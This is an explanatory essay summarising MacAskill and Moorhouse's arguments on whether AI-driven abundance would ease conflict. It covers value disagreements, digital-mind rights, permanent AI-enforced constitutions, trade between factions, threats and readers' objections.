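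MacAskill and Moorhouse say that they know of no standard discussion of this question, and that popular fiction tends to assume attackers would have the advantage. Wiblin raised a similar worry about the solar system, where someone could destroy a colony on Mars by dropping a large mass on it. If attackers generally had the advantage, settlers would have constant reasons to strike first. MacAskill replied that he makes no claim about whether attack or defence is easier within the solar system. He argues that whoever starts first there could soon have far more industry than anyone else.

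Defence-dominance would partly support the view that abundance brings peace, because settled star systems would have little reason to attack one another. But it would also raise the stakes of the initial race, since the losers could never capture what they had missed. If attack were easier, early claims would matter less, but settlers would have more to fear from their neighbours.

If the stars were divided equally among the people alive today, each person would get more than 100 billion, which is more than enough to live in comfort. Groups would therefore have reason to race for stars only if they wanted them for something beyond comfort, or feared what their rivals would do with them.

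## Disagreements about values

Many people care about more than their own comfort, including how others live, how humans treat animals and what kinds of beings should exist. If AI made everyone rich, someone who thinks eating meat is cruel would still object to it. They would have more to spend on opposing it, but the meat industry would also have more to spend on defending it.

### Who owns a digital mind

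MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a dispute of this kind over digital minds, AI systems that may be conscious and so may matter morally. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that companies will build vast numbers of AIs without any agreement on whether they can suffer, because nobody knows what makes a being conscious. Commercial pressure will confuse the question further, since customers will want companions that act as if they have feelings, while developers will benefit from AIs that deny having feelings or prefer to serve. If AIs are property, their owners will gain by designing them purely for output. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to factory farming, where breeders have produced chickens that grow about four times as fast as those of the 1950s.

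Suppose one side believes AIs have rights and the other owns a million AIs. Doubling everyone's wealth would give the owners more to enjoy, but it wouldn't end the ownership, which is what their opponents want. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't use this case to answer the abundance objection, but it fits well, because the abundance they describe would consist largely of AI labour. Anyone who regards AI assistants as slaves would therefore see a richer world as one with more slaves.

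Wealth could still settle part of the dispute, because rich owners could afford to treat their AIs well. But some of the rights that MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss, including rights to earn wages, hold property and sue humans, would cost owners much more. Voting rights would be even harder to settle, because if every copy of an AI had a vote, most political power would go to whichever AIs copied themselves fastest. An owner who would gladly pay for better conditions might fight hard to prevent that.

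People also disagree about who should inherit the future. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse contrasts people who want recognisably human values to guide the future with people who hope for successors radically unlike us. Both groups want to avoid an AI catastrophe, but they may disagree deeply about what should happen if we avoid one. Moorhouse thinks they might find a compromise.

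### Why agreement may shrink

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that wealth and technology could make moral disagreements worse. People with different values now agree that health and money are good, partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, people will turn to what they value for its own sake. One person may think a good life consists of pleasure, and another that it consists of getting what you want. Today both would want to cure the same diseases, but with enough technology, the first might choose constant bliss with hardly any desires left, which the second might not consider a good life.

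People also conform because they need their neighbours. Under pressure from the US government, the Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. A group that could supply all its own needs would have less reason to conform, although it might still fear attack.

Some evidence points the other way. The World Values Survey, which compares attitudes across countries, shows that societies tend to become more secular and to value self-expression more as they industrialise. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that this may reflect a single course of history that could have gone differently, or may be a product of economies that depend on human labour. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect the trend to continue after advanced AI. But their own prediction is also speculative, since no society has been rich enough to test it.

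### Making values permanent

In a democracy, people who lose an argument can try again at the next election. Advanced AI could take away that second chance. A government could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests. Religious believers might alter their own brains so they could never lose their faith, then do the same to their children. A world government with no rivals might write a constitution that lasted an extremely long time.

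MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, explains how such a constitution could work. The world's dominant power would train an AI to understand and enforce it, give that AI authority over robot soldiers and police, and store copies of the AI in several places. Other AIs might drift from their goals as they learned, so the government would reload a copy of the original AI to check them. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. The government might not need to oppress anyone, because it could design new citizens, whether AI or human, to support it.

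A government does not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can hold power for ten years, use that time to secure another 20, and then use those to secure 40 more. Whether they last forever depends on how quickly their risk of losing power falls. For example, if they have a 10% chance of losing power in every period, they will eventually lose it. If that chance halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have about an 81% chance of keeping power forever.

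This makes winning early much more important. A religious minority that expects a permanent constitution to outlaw its faith will not accept a higher income as compensation. Its opponents may be just as afraid of the constitution the minority would write. Both sides would have less to fear from a constitution that guaranteed tolerance, but they would have to agree on it before either could impose its own.

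MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen. He estimates that events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty (measured as variance) in how good the long-term future will be.

### A trade that works

The strongest reply is that groups with different values don't have to agree, because there will be enough for each to get most of what it wants. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people with ordinary ideas of a good society could have the Milky Way, while utilitarians who want to create as much happiness as possible could have all the other galaxies we can reach. Both groups would get nearly everything they hoped for. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a compromise like this is the most likely way to reach a future at least half as good as the best we could achieve.

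An invented example shows why the gains could be so large. Two groups, the Gardeners and the Builders, each own half of 10,000 star systems. The Gardeners care only about the 100 systems nearest Earth, which they want to leave wild. The Builders want to fill as many systems as possible with happy people and don't mind where. At first the Gardeners have 50 of the systems they care about, and the Builders have 5,000, so each group achieves half of its goals. Then the Gardeners swap their 4,950 distant systems for the Builders' 50 nearby ones. The Gardeners now have everything they wanted, and the Builders have 99%.

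Trade works here because the groups value different places. Groups could also gain by trading if one wanted benefits sooner, accepted more risk or preferred a different kind of planet. Sometimes the same resources could satisfy both groups. For example, people who value only pleasure and people who value wisdom might create a society of beings who are both blissful and wise. AI would also make deals easier to negotiate and, if the commitment technology described earlier works, to enforce.

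MacAskill and Moorhouse apply this to digital minds. Even if most people cared little about the welfare of AIs, a minority who cared a lot could pay the others to improve it, provided the improvements were cheap. This resolves part of the dispute over ownership. But someone who thinks owning a mind is wrong may refuse to pay owners to treat their AIs more kindly, just as some people accept that carbon offsets help the climate but think it wrong to buy them.

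### Wants that wealth does not satisfy

Whether trade can satisfy everyone depends on how quickly people stop wanting more. Spending on personal comfort usually has steeply diminishing returns, but spending on doing good often does not, since helping 2,000 people may seem twice as good as helping 1,000. Very rich people who care only slightly about others might therefore still spend most of their money on them.

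For example, suppose that an extra dollar of personal spending is worth 1/c to someone who already spends c dollars on themselves, and that every dollar they give to a good cause is worth one millionth. This person will keep the first million dollars and give away the rest. With $2 million they will give half, and with $1 billion they will give 99.9%.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the logic, but note that a want can be linear without being altruistic. Someone might want to own galaxies as collector's items, build endless shrines to themselves or live with thousands of blissful copies of themselves. Ideological aims can be just as hard to satisfy. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give about $50 billion a year to charity, roughly 6% of the $800 billion a year that their combined wealth of about $16 trillion could produce. This is weak evidence about how people millions of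 times richer than we are would behave, but it doesn't suggest that generosity rises automatically with wealth.

If two groups have linear wants for the same resources, trade may help neither. In the example, if the Gardeners wanted every star system left wild, each system they gained would be a loss for the Builders. Similar values don't necessarily make trade easier. Two groups devoted to worshipping different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

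Abundance could therefore make some bargains harder. People who are not yet rich may accept a deal that gives them a comfortable life. Once they are comfortable, they may want only things that no amount of resources can provide. This is another reason to bargain early. Even so, they might not fight, because a destructive war would still leave less to divide.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also ask what would happen if most people pursued their own interests. Adam Smith observed that bakers feed us to earn a living, and self-interest has helped make the world far richer. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could produce an enormously better world, but not one close to the best possible, because people might create digital servants with poor lives if doing so benefited them. Widespread self-interest supports the abundance objection fairly well as long as people want only comfort, though the main victims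 would be those who could not bargain at all.

### How a threat spoils the trade

Suppose the Gardeners learn that the Builders hate suffering. Instead of trading, the Gardeners demand the 50 nearby systems for nothing and threaten to fill 100 of their own distant systems with suffering minds if the Builders refuse. To the Builders, one such system is as bad as 100 happy systems are good. The table shows the results of this invented case.

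| Outcome | Gardeners' goals achieved | Builders' goals achieved |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 50% | 50% |
| Trade | 100% | 99% |
| Builders give in to the threat | 100% | 49.5% |
| Builders refuse and the Gardeners carry out the threat | 50% | −50% |

The Gardeners might prefer the threat to the trade because it lets them keep their distant systems to bargain with later. They would also lose almost nothing by carrying it out, since they have no other use for those systems. Diminishing returns therefore reduce the sacrifice involved in the threat as well as in the trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not spell out this weakness in the abundance argument.

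Carrying out threats could do great damage even if it used few resources. A footnote in MacAskill's series covers threats carried out with 1% of all resources. The worst of these reduce the value of the future by only two percentage points if good and bad things count equally, but they make its overall value negative if bad things count 100 times as much.

Threats also give reckless people an advantage. A group can believably threaten to release a plague that would kill its own members only if it doesn't value their lives. Digital minds would make new kinds of blackmail possible. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone threatening to harm a simulation of the victim's family. The victim might pay even without knowing whether the simulation could feel anything.

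Governments could outlaw such threats, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that groups with different values would agree on a reliable ban. Current blackmail laws do not cover every harmful threat, and threats are hard to distinguish from ordinary bargaining. A ban on creating suffering minds might be easier to write than a general ban on threats, though people would first have to agree on which minds can suffer. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not studied threats closely, and they do not estimate how often people would carry them out.

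Trade can fail even when nobody makes threats. A majority might ban something that it cares little about but a minority values greatly. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the drug MDMA, which most rich countries prohibit. Power could also become so concentrated that many values would have nobody to bargain for them.

### Readers' objections

A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether blackmail would remain a problem if there are objective moral truths, since blackmailers seem too confident in their own values and greater intelligence might correct that. The reply was that many people might still not act on the right moral views. That is a good answer, because blackmailers may understand morality perfectly well and simply want the money. The reader's point is stronger for ideological conflicts, where people who became less certain might become more willing to compromise.

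Another reader objected that there will be many AIs with different goals, which will make clashes over values more complicated than MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose. Each faction might use its own AI to develop its worldview, and the AIs might need something like a United Nations. MacAskill and Moorhouse replied that they had never assumed a single AI and had explicitly argued that AI advice would not make everyone agree. The reader acknowledged misreading the essay. The reader's suggestion still supports their case, since having its own superintelligent adviser could make each faction better at defending what it already believed.

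In a comment on MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), a forum summary of the essay, a reader called OscarD made a more hopeful criticism, suggesting that richer and happier people have more time and emotional capacity to think about ethics. OscarD also suggested that ending the worst childhood abuse might prevent some of the worst adult behaviour. OscarD accepted that the figures on charity count against the idea about wealth, but noted that richer people care more about political issues beyond their material needs.

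Moorhouse partly agreed, but replied that even for the very rich, thinking about ethics competes with other uses of free time, and that social competition still affects their behavior. He added that as it becomes cheaper to help others, it usually becomes cheaper for those others to help themselves, though this is not true of animals. It might not be true of digital minds either, if they had no right to own anything. OscarD's suggestion is plausible for ordinary cruelty, but less so for disputes between people who have thought hard about ethics and reached opposite conclusions.

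OscarD also questioned the argument about concentrated power. A few rulers chosen at random could as easily include unusually many people with good values as unusually few, so the average share of power held by good people would not change. Concentration makes things worse on average only if giving good people their first 1% of power achieves more than adding another 1% to a larger share. MacAskill confirmed that this was the intended argument. Trade makes it plausible, because even a small group can buy what it values most when others place little value on it.

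Other readers think MacAskill and Moorhouse are too hopeful. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one argued that threats and obstacles to trade make a near-perfect future so unlikely that people should focus on reliably improving the society they have. Moorhouse hopes that both aims will usually recommend the same actions, such as preventing a small group from taking power. The objection is about what people should aim for, not how abundance would affect conflict. But it fits the evidence on trade, because a deal that leaves every group safe and fairly satisfied is much easier to reach than one that gives each group almost everything it wants.
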